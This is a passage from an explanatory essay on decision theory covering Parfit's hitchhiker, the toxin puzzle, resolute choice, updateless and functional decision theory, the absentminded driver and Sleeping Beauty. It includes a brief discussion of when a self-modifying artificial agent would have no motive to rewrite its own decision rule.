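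One can doubt that addition, because a disposition may be useful only for its effect on other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story of Parfit's in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man expects the robber to shoot them all anyway, so that nobody can describe the getaway car to the police. He takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational and begins begging the robber to kill the children he loves. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying. Taking the drug was sensible, but few people would call what he says under its influence rational.

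Greene restates Gauthier's proposal in terms of plans instead of dispositions. If at some time t₀ it maximizes expected utility to follow a plan that involves doing A at a later time t₁, then the agent should do A at t₁. The proposal doesn't specify t₀. If t₀ is midnight in the desert, before the driver has made up his mind, the best plan is to pay, but if t₀ is any later time, the best plan is to keep the money, and the proposal gives the same answer as the theories it was meant to replace.

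Edward McClennen's resolute choice ties t₀ to a resolution the agent actually made. When she recognizes a plan as the best one, she resolves to follow it, and she later acts on that resolution. Greene compares this to dropping an anchor in time. Once home, she decides whether to pay the driver by how good paying was when she made the resolution. In most situations a resolute chooser acts like any other maximizer, but if she resolves at midnight to pay the driver, she pays him in the morning.

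### Should the man drink the toxin?

Kavka's toxin puzzle is a harder test of resoluteness. The billionaire pays the man for intending to drink the toxin, whether or not he drinks it. Kavka forbids the man to hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for backing out, and the man can see at midnight that by the afternoon he will have no reason to drink. Presumably he can't intend to do something he is confident he won't do, so he can't earn the million unless he can rely on his later self to drink anyway.

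According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier and McClennen answer that a rational agent follows the procedure of deliberation that best serves his concerns, even when it doesn't lead him to the act that best serves them. A man who always chooses the best act will fail to form the intention to drink the toxin, so he will get no money, but a man who is willing to carry out a plan he did well to adopt can form the intention and collect the million. Gauthier and McClennen hold that he is then rationally required to drink.

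Their answer assumes that he can't intend to drink and then back out. If he can, that plan is better than drinking, and even someone who always follows the best earlier plan should not drink the toxin. The puzzle therefore depends partly on how intentions work. The hitchhiker's case doesn't, because the driver is predicting what she will do.

Many people find it absurd to drink the toxin once the money is in the bank, and they count this result against Gauthier and McClennen. Michael Bratman gives resoluteness a more limited role. He thinks there is a general rational pressure to stick to a plan that has nothing wrong with it, but he also asks how the agent will see matters when the plan is complete. Someone who keeps spending her retirement contributions on small luxuries will regret it in old age, so she should keep to her plan of saving. By this test, the man seems to have no reason to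 drink. If he doesn't, he will be healthy the next day, just as rich, and have nothing to regret. But the hitchhiker won't regret keeping her money either. If a plan gets its authority from the regret the agent would feel at abandoning it, a theorist who excuses the man on this ground can't use regret as a reason for the hitchhiker to pay.

### Agents who had no warning

Resolute choice also doesn't help an agent who learns of a prediction too late. In Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, the man doesn't hear of the psychologist's Friday prediction until Monday, so he had no chance to make a resolution beforehand. Under McClennen's rule he therefore accepts the $1,000, as a causal agent would, and probably doesn't find a million dollars in his account.

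Greene credits Chrisoula Andreou with drawing attention to open Newcomb problems in which nobody forewarns the agent, which she calls "Newxin puzzles". Suppose that the psychologist is 90% reliable and makes the offer to two resolute choosers who differ only in that one knew about it in advance. The one who knew has resolved to refuse, and can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. The other accepts, and can expect 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. It is hard to believe that one should refuse and the other accept just because somebody happened to mention the psychologist to one of them.

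The same cases bear on a practical argument for treating intentions as reasons. As John Broome summarizes it, our lives go better if intentions are reasons than if they aren't, so intentions are reasons. Greene replies that the argument fails by its own practical standard, because a rule that requires an actual commitment will sometimes lead to worse results than a rule that does not.

In a footnote, McClennen left open the possibility that the relevant fact is what the agent would have resolved if she had considered the matter earlier, but he didn't develop the idea. If hypothetical resolutions count, it no longer matters whether she actually made one. But then we can't use the moment of her resolution to fix the standpoint, so we need some other way to choose it.

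### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

In 2010 Christopher Meacham formulated a rule of this kind, without explicitly endorsing it. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem that an agent could face. Under cohesive decision theory, she does what belongs to the comprehensive strategy that is best by her initial credences, meaning the probabilities she had at the start. Greene gives the formula for the cohesive expected utility of a strategy CS:

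CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w)

Here w is a possible world, u(w) is its utility, and ic(w : CS) is its initial probability on the supposition that she follows CS. Meacham uses the colon to leave open whether that supposition is causal or evidential. His formula differs from the ordinary one in using initial credences instead of present ones and evaluating strategies instead of acts. It doesn't require her to have made a resolution, so it can apply even if nobody warned her of the prediction.

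We still need to know what her initial credences are. On one interpretation, they are her "ur-priors", the credences she should have if she had no evidence. Greene compares this to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules for their society without knowing their own place in it. Meacham's agent chooses plans only for herself, but she too must set aside what she knows about her situation.

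Greene objects that she will also have to set aside what day it is. Suppose that the driver makes his prediction on July 1, 2013. If today is earlier than that, a plan of paying can improve her chance of rescue. If today is later, the plan can only cost her money. Let q be the probability that she gives, without any evidence, to its being earlier. With a nearly perfect predictor, a plan of paying $1,000 gains her about $999,000 if it is earlier and loses her $1,000 if it is later. So she should pay only if

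q × $999,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000

or when q is above 0.001. If July 1 comes near the beginning of the period in which she could be living, q may be lower than that, and she will keep her money. The threshold also rises with the price of the rescue. At q = 0.5, she refuses to pay anything above $500,000, although in the desert she would gladly have agreed to pay $600,000 for a rescue worth $1,000,000. Greene thinks that a rule shouldn't make her choice depend on where the date of the prediction falls among all the days on which she might be alive.

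His objection assumes a causal reading of Meacham's colon. On an evidential reading, she asks how likely rescue is if she is someone who would pay. The answer is 90% or more whether or not the prediction has already been made, because she has set aside all evidence of how it came out. Greene can't adopt this reading, because he rejects evidential expected utility.

### Starting from the beginning

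Greene's own rule, inceptive maximization, keeps causal expected utility but changes the time from which the agent evaluates her options. The agent asks which plan would have been best if, at the beginning, she had imagined facing her current choice, and she follows that plan.

In answering, she can use what she has since learned about the case. Suppose the hitchhiker discovers at home that the driver had no ability to predict what she would do. A plan to pay would then not have improved her chance of rescue, so under Greene's rule she should keep her money. She assesses the plan using what she now knows about how the prediction worked, but from a time before the driver made the prediction.

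One of Greene's reasons for preferring causal expected utility is the smoking lesion. In this imaginary case, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for smoking. An evidential agent seems to have reason not to smoke, since smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. But chance alone determines who develops it. Even a plan never to smoke, made before the lesion formed, would not have made it less likely, so an inceptive maximizer who enjoys smoking will smoke. By contrast, having a plan to refuse the psychologist's $1,000 before he makes his prediction does make the million more likely, so she refuses the $1,000.

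"The beginning" could mean the beginning of the agent's life, but Greene suggests that it may be better to take it to be the beginning of everything. If it meant the beginning of her life, a prediction would affect what she should do if it was made moments after her birth but not if it was made moments before, and Greene thinks this distinction arbitrary. The agent didn't exist at the beginning of everything, so no self of hers ever occupied that standpoint. On this reading, the hitchhiker who pays is evaluating her plans as if from a time before anyone could have predicted what she would do, rather than deferring to her midnight self or any other self.

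Greene specifies that she also evaluates plans with her present utility function, so in this respect her present self still decides. The Russian nobleman is a leftist at twenty and a rightist at sixty. At twenty, he uses the desires he has then and signs away half his inheritance to the left. At sixty, he asks which plan would have been best from the beginning for the causes he supports now, and he gives the remaining $50,000 to the right. He still loses the whole inheritance. Inceptive maximization can settle a conflict that arises because a prediction has passed from the future into the past, but not one that arises because the agent's desires have changed.

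### One prediction inside another

Greene considers a rule that doesn't go back so far, which he calls retrograde maximization. Under this rule, an agent should do A if, at some earlier time, the best plan involved doing A. He thinks it gives the right answer for the hitchhiker and the man on his way to the bank, but he rejects it because of a case in which two people make predictions at different times.

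The case adds a kinder psychologist to Joyce's story. She makes her prediction first, and gives the agent $1,000,000,000 if she expects him to accept the $1,000. Later the original psychologist makes his own prediction, and gives the agent $1,000,000 if he expects him to refuse it. Both are 90% reliable. Before either prediction, the plan of accepting is worth

0.9 × $1,000,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $900,101,000

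and the plan of refusing is worth

0.1 × $1,000,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $100,900,000.

Between the predictions, the agent either has the billion or doesn't, and his plan can affect only the million and the $1,000. After both predictions, only the $1,000 is at stake. Leaving out any money that his plan can no longer affect, the values are as follows:

| When he evaluates the plan | Accept the $1,000 | Refuse the $1,000 |
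|---|---|---|
| Before both predictions | $900,101,000 | $100,900,000 |
| Between the predictions | $101,000 | $900,000 |
| After both predictions | $1,000 | $0 |

So at one earlier time his best plan was to accept, and at another it was to refuse. Retrograde maximization would require him to do both. Resolute choice would make his decision depend on when he first heard of the psychologists. If he heard between the two predictions, he would resolve to refuse, and a man who will refuse can expect about $800 million less than one who will accept.

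Greene concludes that an agent must evaluate plans from a time before every prediction that bears on the choice, and he puts the standpoint at the beginning to make sure of this. His case also shows that an earlier standpoint can be worse than the present. An agent who ignores all his past plans accepts the $1,000, just as an inceptive maximizer does, and the only standpoint that favours refusing is the one in the middle. (That is so on a causal calculation. An evidential agent who had not yet learned whether he had the billion would want to accept even then, since refusing would suggest that he didn't have it.)

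### Updateless and functional decision theory

Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory in 2009. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, explain it informally as asking which action you would have wanted to commit yourself to, had you considered that you might end up in your present situation. The agent evaluates her options by her prior, meaning the probabilities that she had before her observations. A policy assigns an act to each observation she might make. In the later version of the theory, she follows the policy π with the highest value of

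E(u | she follows π)

where E is the expected value calculated from the prior. Suppose she faces the coin toss in which she can win $2 on heads only if she would have paid $1 on tails. By her prior, the policy of paying is worth 50 cents. She does not recalculate that value when she sees tails, so she pays.

Dai's first version had the agent choose her response to one observation at a time, which can leave her responses poorly coordinated. Demski and colleagues describe an agent who must press a red or a green button, then forgets doing so and must choose again, knowing that this is her second turn. She gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If r is the probability that she presses red on the other turn, then pressing red is worth 5r and pressing green is worth 10(1 − r). She therefore presses red whenever r is above two-thirds, and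 may get only $5 when she could have had $10. Dai corrected this in 2010 by having the agent choose her responses to both observations together.

This is close to Meacham's rule, with ur-priors as the initial credences and an evidential reading of the colon. Demski and colleagues also leave time and causation out of their formal model, to stay close to the spirit of the theory. So Greene's objection about dates doesn't apply to it. The prior comes before the agent's evidence but need not belong to any particular day of her life.

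Functional decision theory sounds similar and is often mentioned along with it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) name Gauthier, Meacham and Dai among those who had explored related ideas. According to the theory, an agent should treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. If two calculators on opposite sides of the world both work out 6,288 + 1,048, neither affects the other, but each will show 7,336. Similarly, someone who predicts an agent accurately may have a mental model of her that reaches her decision by the same reasoning.

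In one of their examples, an agent and her psychological twin are in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects, because her act can't affect her twin's. A functional agent cooperates, because she reasons that she and her twin are following the same procedure, so both will cooperate or both will defect. In the smoking case, however, the lesion doesn't result from any reasoning about what the functional agent will do, so she thinks her chance of cancer is the same whether or not she smokes. Like an inceptive maximizer, she refuses the psychologist's money and smokes.

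The functional theory is about what depends on an agent's choice, while the updateless theory is about which probabilities she should use to evaluate a policy. Both matter in Parfit's Hitchhiker. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a functional agent does better there than a causal or an evidential agent, and can adopt the best predisposition on the spot without binding herself. But to see the point of paying once she is home, she has to consider that the driver would have left her in the desert if her procedure had told her to keep the money, and she must give weight to that possibility even though she knows she is home. It is also less clear how the functional theory applies if the driver has only learned from long experience which motorists pay, since he may have no model of her reasoning.

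### No motive to rewrite the rule

Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem is made, a causal agent would want to rewrite her own decision rule so that she took one box. Demski and colleagues ask when an agent would not want to rewrite its rule. They are interested in artificial agents, which might one day be able to modify their own programs, and whose designers would want a safeguard to last. They distinguish an agent at one moment from the agent over time, and say that the agent at an earlier moment "trusts" the agent at a later one if it would not prefer to modify that later agent, given the opportunity.

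Demski and colleagues' simplest result is about the version of updateless decision theory in which the agent chooses her whole policy at once. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that her results depend only on how she behaves and not on how she reaches her decisions. For any policy that involves rewriting herself, there is another that leads to the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. In a fair world the two policies are worth the same, so she can never strictly prefer to rewrite herself.

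They don't find this very satisfying, because the agent settles everything in one calculation and leaves her later selves no real decision. No realistic agent could work out in advance what to do in every situation. They therefore sketch a second result for the version in which she chooses one response at a time. She knows she will follow the same rule later, but not what she will choose. They need much stronger assumptions to show that she still has no motive to rewrite herself. Each modification can change her response to only one observation, and her separate choices must not go wrong as they did with the buttons. She must also know how good her later choice will be before she knows what it is, which they compare to knowing the value of your next move in chess before you have found it.

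If these results hold up, an updateless agent can leave a later choice to herself without wanting to bind herself, as the hitchhiker in the desert could not. She judges her later choices by her own prior, however, so if that prior is foolish, she will approve of foolish choices. The results therefore show that the rule is stable, but a defender still has to explain why that prior should govern her choices.

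### Why follow a standpoint that knew less?

An agent who follows an updateless rule still uses what she learns. Her policy can be to take the bus if it rains and walk if it doesn't, and she has to look outside to follow it. But when she works out which policy is best, she includes the possibilities she has ruled out. Demski and colleagues use a variation on the coin toss to show that including them often makes no difference.

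A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $10. On tails, he gives her $100 if she would have paid on heads. The coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and he lets her see some practice tosses before the toss that counts. Suppose he considers only what she would do after seeing those particular tosses. If p is the probability of heads given those tosses, paying has an expected value of 100(1 − p) − 10p dollars, so she should pay if p is below 10/11 and refuse if it is higher. In this case, an updateless agent uses the practice tosses as evidence in the same way as any other agent.

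Now suppose that on tails he gives her the $100 with a probability equal to her overall chance of paying, counting all the practice tosses she might have seen. If a series of practice tosses has prior probability s, planning to pay after it adds 0.5 × s × $100 = $50 × s to her expected winnings, because the prior chance of tails on the coin that counts is one half. The plan costs her at most $10 × s. She should therefore pay after every series, even one that convinces her the coin will land heads.

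So an updateless agent departs from her present information only when someone's treatment of her depends on what she would do in situations she isn't in. This makes the rule less strange, but it leaves the central question open, because the agent who has seen tails and is asked to pay is in that position. She knows she can't collect on heads. If we tell her that paying was the best policy by her prior, she can agree and ask why she should still maximize expected value by that prior.

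Martín Soto, replying to comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, grants that updatelessness is exactly what an agent needs if she has a prior and simply wants to maximize expected value according to it. But he thinks updateless agents will probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they can become trapped in mistaken priors and are more likely to fail to coordinate with one another.

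The game of Chicken illustrates both risks. Two drivers head towards each other, and each must swerve or drive on. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a driver, swerving is worth 0, and a crash is worth −100. Each driver initially thinks it 95% likely that the other will swerve if he commits to driving on. By that prior, committing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so each commits without waiting to learn more about the other, and they crash. Either could have avoided the crash by watching the other and responding, but a driver who is known to do this invites the other to commit first. An agent who lets new information change his choice can thus lose a strategic advantage, while one who doesn't relies heavily on his first guess.

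One might reply that a good prior would allow for such dangers. A participant in the online discussion *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* accepts that this helps, but points out that "eventually your prior needs to end". He thinks that in a complex world this will happen long before an agent knows enough to commit herself to something forever. The opposing view in the discussion is that trapped priors are a symptom of a faulty way of weighing evidence, which updatelessness would cure. That may be right about an agent who has thought of the relevant possibilities but given them the wrong weight. Updatelessness is less help to an agent whose prior left a possibility out, since she can't have chosen a sensible response to something she never considered.

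Defenders of earlier standpoints also disagree about how much of her knowledge the agent should set aside. Suppose the game depends on the parity of the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin toss. If the agent begins with no idea what the digit is, she will want to be someone who pays if it turns out to be odd. Later she learns that it is odd. An updateless agent whose prior leaves the digit uncertain will pay. It is less clear what an inceptive maximizer should do, because the digit was already odd at the beginning of everything. To treat it as uncertain, she would have to set aside her mathematical knowledge too, and Greene's definition leaves open whether she should.

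An agent who sets aside the mathematics she knows may have little left to reason with. Demski and colleagues describe this as a problem for any agent with limited ability to calculate. Before such an agent has had time to think, its beliefs can be almost anything, so the commitments it would have made then are more or less arbitrary. They would like the agent to act as if it had updated its beliefs whenever that is advantageous, but they don't yet know what conditions on its beliefs would guarantee this.

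People are in much the same position, since nobody wants to be governed by the opinions she had as an infant. Greene mentions a variant of Meacham's rule in which the agent averages over the initial credences she now thinks she might have had. She could instead use the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation. Either way, she has to rely on her present judgment to work out what those credences were or should have been. She can try to do this without considering whether the answer will cost her $1,000, but her present self will still have helped choose the standpoint she is supposed to obey.

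## Can the best plan and the best present choice be made to agree?

An agent who pays the driver because paying was best from an earlier standpoint has to set aside her knowledge that she is already home. Some theorists hope to avoid this. They keep the rule that she should do what looks best now, and ask whether it would lead her to the best plan if she had the right beliefs about her own position. Philosophers call beliefs about who, when or where one is "self-locating". Someone could know the whole history of the world and still lack them, just as a person who has lost count of the days can have an accurate calendar and not know today's date.

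### The absentminded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example. A woman sits in a bar, planning her drive home. The second highway exit leads home, which is worth 4 to her. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if she drives past both, she spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when she reaches one she won't remember whether she has already passed another.

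She can't tell the exits apart, so she can't plan to do different things at them. If she always leaves, she gets 0, and if she always drives on, she gets 1, so she plans to drive on. When she comes to an exit, it is equally likely to be the first or the second, given her plan. Leaving gets her 0 at the first and 4 at the second, so it is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 on average. That is more than the 1 she gets from driving on, so she now wants to leave. But if she is a driver who leaves, she would have left at the first exit, so this must be the first, and she should drive on. Piccione and Rubinstein stress that her tastes haven't changed and that she has learned nothing, since she always knew she would come to an exit.

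She can do better by leaving the matter to chance. Suppose she drives on with probability p at each exit, using a fresh randomization each time. She gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. But she still seems to want to change the plan on the road. A driver who follows it reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so when she comes to an exit, her credence that it is the first should be 3/5. Suppose she now picks a new p for this exit and any later one. The new plan is worth 4p − 3p² if she is at the first exit and 4 − 3p if she is at the second, or on average

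0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 if she keeps to the plan. The only plan she would not want to revise in this way is to drive on with probability 4/9, but its expected payoff when she evaluates it in the bar is only about 1.19.

### One exit at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that this produces any paradox or inconsistency. At an exit, she can decide only what to do at that exit. If she reaches another, she will have forgotten her decision, so she can't assume that a new policy she chooses now will govern what she does later.

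Suppose, then, that her credence in being at the first exit is 3/5, and that she expects to drive on with probability 2/3 at the other exit whatever she does now. Leaving is worth

3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

and driving on is worth

3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

She has no reason to depart from the plan.

The two values are equal for a general reason. If she expects to drive on with probability p everywhere, her credence that she is at the first exit should be 1/(1 + p). Driving on is then better than leaving by

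(4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

and 4 − 6p is the slope of V(p), the rate at which the plan's value rises as p increases. So driving on looks better to her exactly when a slightly higher p would have made a better plan, and the two acts look equally good when p is already best.

The driver's expected payoff rises from 4/3 to 8/5 when she reaches an exit, which may seem odd because she was certain to reach one. It rises because trips on which she drives past the first exit give her two occasions to assess her prospects instead of one, and those are also the trips that go well. In a short companion paper, *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann and colleagues argue that absentmindedness can change probabilities without any new information.

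Piccione and Rubinstein include the 8/5 calculation in their paper and thank Aumann and Roger Myerson for helpful discussions of it, but they don't think it settles the matter. The driver might instead reason that whatever leads her to leave here would also lead her to leave at the other exit. They find both ways of reasoning somewhat appealing but don't think either is universally valid. They also suggest that the ordinary theory may not apply, because it assumes that the possible states of the world don't depend on what the agent does, but whether the driver is at the second exit depends on what she did at the first.

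### Halfers and thirders

The credence of 3/5 comes from one of two competing rules. Philosophers usually compare them using the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Halfers answer 1/2, because she knew she would wake either way. Thirders answer 1/3, because if the experiment is repeated many times, a third of the awakenings follow heads.

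Under generalized thirding, an agent's credence in being at a given point is proportional to the number of times she should expect to be there. The driver should expect to be at the first exit once and at the second 2/3 times on average, so her credence in being at the first is 3/5. Under generalized double halving, she keeps the advance probability of each complete course of events in which she would at some point have her present information, and divides that probability equally among the points where she would have that information. The rule is called "double" because a Sleeping Beauty who follows it keeps a credence of 1/2 in heads even after someone tells her it is Monday. The driver's credence in being at the first exit is then 2/3. If she again holds her conduct at the other exit fixed, driving on is worth 5/3 and leaving is worth 4/3, so she no longer has reason to follow the best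 plan.

In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock used a pair of bets to argue against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty pays $15 for a bet that returns $30 on tails. Each time she wakes, she pays $10 for a bet that returns $20 on heads. If the coin lands heads, she spends $25 and gets $20 back. If it lands tails, she spends $35 and gets $30 back. A halfer who follows CDT thinks each bet is fair when she is offered it. If the terms were slightly better, she would accept them all and still lose money however the coin landed.

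A halfer who follows EDT avoids the loss by refusing the second bet. When she wakes, she takes her decision as evidence of what she does at any other awakening, so she expects that accepting would gain her $10 on heads but lose her $20 on tails. She considers heads and tails equally likely, so she refuses. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers in this way and argues that CDT is unsuitable for the problem.

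The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* defends the causal agent with a two-player game. Causal agents who play each other lose $5, and evidential agents who play each other gain $5 on average. But a causal agent with a causal partner would have expected to lose $15 if she had chosen differently, so she made the better choice available to her. In Sleeping Beauty, however, the partner is the same woman on another day, so the defence will appeal mainly to someone who already thinks of an agent's selves as separate deciders.

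### Which pairings work?

Whether a belief rule leads to good choices thus depends on the decision theory used with it. Conitzer illustrates this in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017). Each time Beauty wakes, she chooses Left or Right. Left pays $5 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays $2 if it landed tails. In advance, always choosing Left is worth 0.5 × $5 = $2.50, and always choosing Right is worth 0.5 × 2 × $2 = $2, because on tails she collects twice. If Left pays only $3, Right is the better plan.

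| | Left pays $5 | Left pays $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan in advance | Left ($2.50 against $2.00) | Right ($2.00 against $1.50) |
| CDT with thirding | Left ($1.67 against $1.33) | Right ($1.33 against $1.00) |
| EDT with halving | Left ($2.50 against $2.00) | Right ($2.00 against $1.50) |
| EDT with thirding | Right ($2.67 against $1.67) | Right ($2.67 against $1.00) |
| CDT with halving | Left ($2.50 against $1.00) | Left ($1.50 against $1.00) |

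If the coin lands tails, Beauty's choice counts twice, and she has to allow for this exactly once. A causal thirder allows for it in her credence, and an evidential halfer allows for it by supposing that she will choose the same way on both days. An evidential thirder allows for it in both ways and so overrates Right, while a causal halfer doesn't allow for it at all and so underrates Right.

Rachael Briggs argued in 2010 that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both immune to sure losses in problems of this kind. In a 2022 paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied the pairings in games of imperfect recall, in which the agent forgets something she once knew. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates the 2022 paper's theorem about the causal pairing. A causal thirder who expects to follow a plan will be content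 with it if and only if, for a shift of probability towards each available act, the slope of the advance value at that plan is zero or negative. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved that the best plan always passes this test.

The best plan also passes the evidential test. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) define both this test and the causal one in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. An evidential halfer considers changing what she does at every point where she has exactly the information she has now, while holding fixed what she does everywhere else.

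### White, black and grey rooms

The words "exactly her present information" matter. If Beauty's choice is evidence about what she does when everything looks the same, it should also be evidence about what she does when only the colour of the walls differs. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, uses this idea to construct a set of bets that guarantees her a loss.

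Beauty now always wakes on both days, and on Tuesday she has forgotten Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, she can pay $20 for a bet that returns $42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay $24 for a bet that returns $33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's.

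| | Second coin says grey | Second coin says opposite |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +$22 | −$20 |
| Second bet, Monday | −$24 | +$9 |
| Second bet, Tuesday | Not offered | +$9 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

Both kinds of agent accept the first bet, which has an expected gain of $1. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. This could be Monday with grey to follow, Monday with black to follow, or Tuesday after black. Conitzer argues that halfers and thirders should both give each possibility a third, so her credence that the coin says opposite is 2/3. A causal agent expects the second bet to return 2/3 × $33 = $22, which is less than it costs, and she refuses. An evidential agent reasons that if she accepts in the white room, she also accepts in the black one. If the coin says opposite, she therefore gains $18 over the two days, and accepting is worth

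2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4.

So she accepts, and loses $2 for certain.

She does this because accepting in a black room loses money only if Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, and she knows that isn't so because she is in a white room. She therefore counts the gains from accepting in black rooms but not the losses. Before the experiment, she would have valued a policy of always taking the second bet at −$3.

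An evidential agent can avoid the loss if she ignores the evidence her choice gives about rooms of another colour. Accepting is then worth 2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2, so she refuses. But it is hard to see why she may ignore that evidence, since an evidential theory is supposed to count all the evidence an act provides.

### Plans she may follow and plans she must reach

These results show that an acting self with suitable beliefs may follow the best plan without thinking she is making a mistake, but not that she must arrive at it. At p = 2/3, the absentminded driver values leaving and driving on equally, so her causal calculation gives her no reason to randomize in those proportions. We can say only that she would want to depart from any other policy. If she expected always to leave, for example, she would be sure that this was the first exit and would want to drive on, and if she expected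 always to drive on, she would want to leave.

An evidential halfer has firmer guidance here. She is sure to meet an exit whatever her policy, so on the road she values driving on with probability p at 4p − 3p², just as she did in the bar, and must choose p = 2/3. But this depends on her having the same information at both exits. The forgetful agent described earlier, who gets $10 for pressing green twice and $5 for pressing red twice, can tell which turn it is. If she expects to press red on the other turn, she does best to press red on this one, so under either pairing she can settle on the plan worth $5.

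Tewolde and colleagues show how large the gap between a satisfactory plan and the best plan can be in practice. They prove that finding the best advance plan and finding a plan that satisfies an evidential halfer are both NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method for either that stays fast as the problem grows. The plans that satisfy a causal thirder are the ones where a gradual search for improvements can stop, so such a search can be used to look for them, though finding one may still take very long in the worst case. Tewolde and colleagues think the subject matters for computer programs because a program may have to delete private data, or may run in many places at once without sharing information between them.

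Others have extended the approach to games with several forgetful players. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) generalize the method in which each self holds the others' conduct fixed, and show that every finite game has a set of policies that satisfies every self of every player. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) also proves that every such game has an equilibrium by causal standards. Neither result implies that the players' policies will be good.

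### Inside the prediction

The driver may meet two exits and Beauty may wake twice, but the agent in Newcomb's problem chooses only once. Self-locating belief can still matter there if the predictor makes his forecast by running an exact simulation of her. The simulated agent also believes that she is standing in front of two boxes, so the real agent can't be sure whether she is real or simulated.

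Cooper and colleagues start from this idea, which several earlier writers had put forward. Suppose the agent thinks it 50% likely that she is in the simulation. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If she is not, it costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

and she takes one box on purely causal grounds. She would do so even if she thought it only 0.1% likely that she was in the simulation. Unlike an agent who follows functional decision theory, she doesn't suppose that one decision settles both the prediction and the real choice. She affects one or the other, without knowing which.

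If the predictor is fallible, the problem becomes a version of Sleeping Beauty. Suppose he tosses a coin, fills the opaque box at random on heads, and runs the simulation on tails, so that he is right 75% of the time. On heads there is one agent in front of the boxes, and on tails there are two, one real and one simulated. A halfer gives probability 1/4 to being simulated and a thirder gives it 1/3, and both will take one box.

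We can treat the hitchhiker in the same way. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the driver simulates her standing at her front door and rescues her if and only if the simulated woman pays. Otherwise he tosses a coin to decide whether to rescue her. Her chance of rescue is then the usual 90% if she would pay and 10% if she wouldn't. If she expects to pay, thirding makes her about 47% confident, once she seems to be home, that she is in the driver's simulation. Paying gains her $999,000 if she is and costs her $1,000 if she isn't, so in expectation it is worth about $470,000 more than keeping the money.

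The same reasoning applies to the coin toss in which the agent can win $2 on heads only if she would have paid $1 on tails. If the predictor simulates her only after heads, then when she seems to see tails, she should be 50% confident that she is in the simulation. Paying therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, the same as the plan had before the toss.

So the conflict disappears, but only because the hitchhiker no longer knows that she is home. Greene's problem stipulates that she does know, so a defender of present-privileged rules can say that the argument changes the case instead of solving it. The argument also requires the simulated woman to care about the real one's money, since she will never spend any herself. If each self cared only about her own fortunes, as Clare does, the simulated woman would have no reason to pay even if she were certain she was simulated.

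The driver may also have just learned from experience what kinds of people pay, without simulating anyone. Cooper and colleagues reply that perhaps an agent should identify with anything that is sure to act exactly as she does, whatever it is made of. That can require strange beliefs. They mention a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins with different coloured shoes. If a twin considers only the possibility that she is someone with the shoe colour she sees, she may defect, although the best plan is to cooperate. To reach that plan, she must give some credence to being the other twin, whose shoes are a different colour.

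### How far the method extends

Most predictions don't match an agent's act so closely. Cooper and colleagues therefore use a dependence function F to describe any connection between her policy and another party's conduct. If she cooperates with probability p, the other party cooperates with probability F(p).

In their main example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin, Theodora, who chooses twice and forgets her first choice in between. If Theodora cooperates both times, Dorothea gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Otherwise she gets 0 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. In the first version of the case,

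F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

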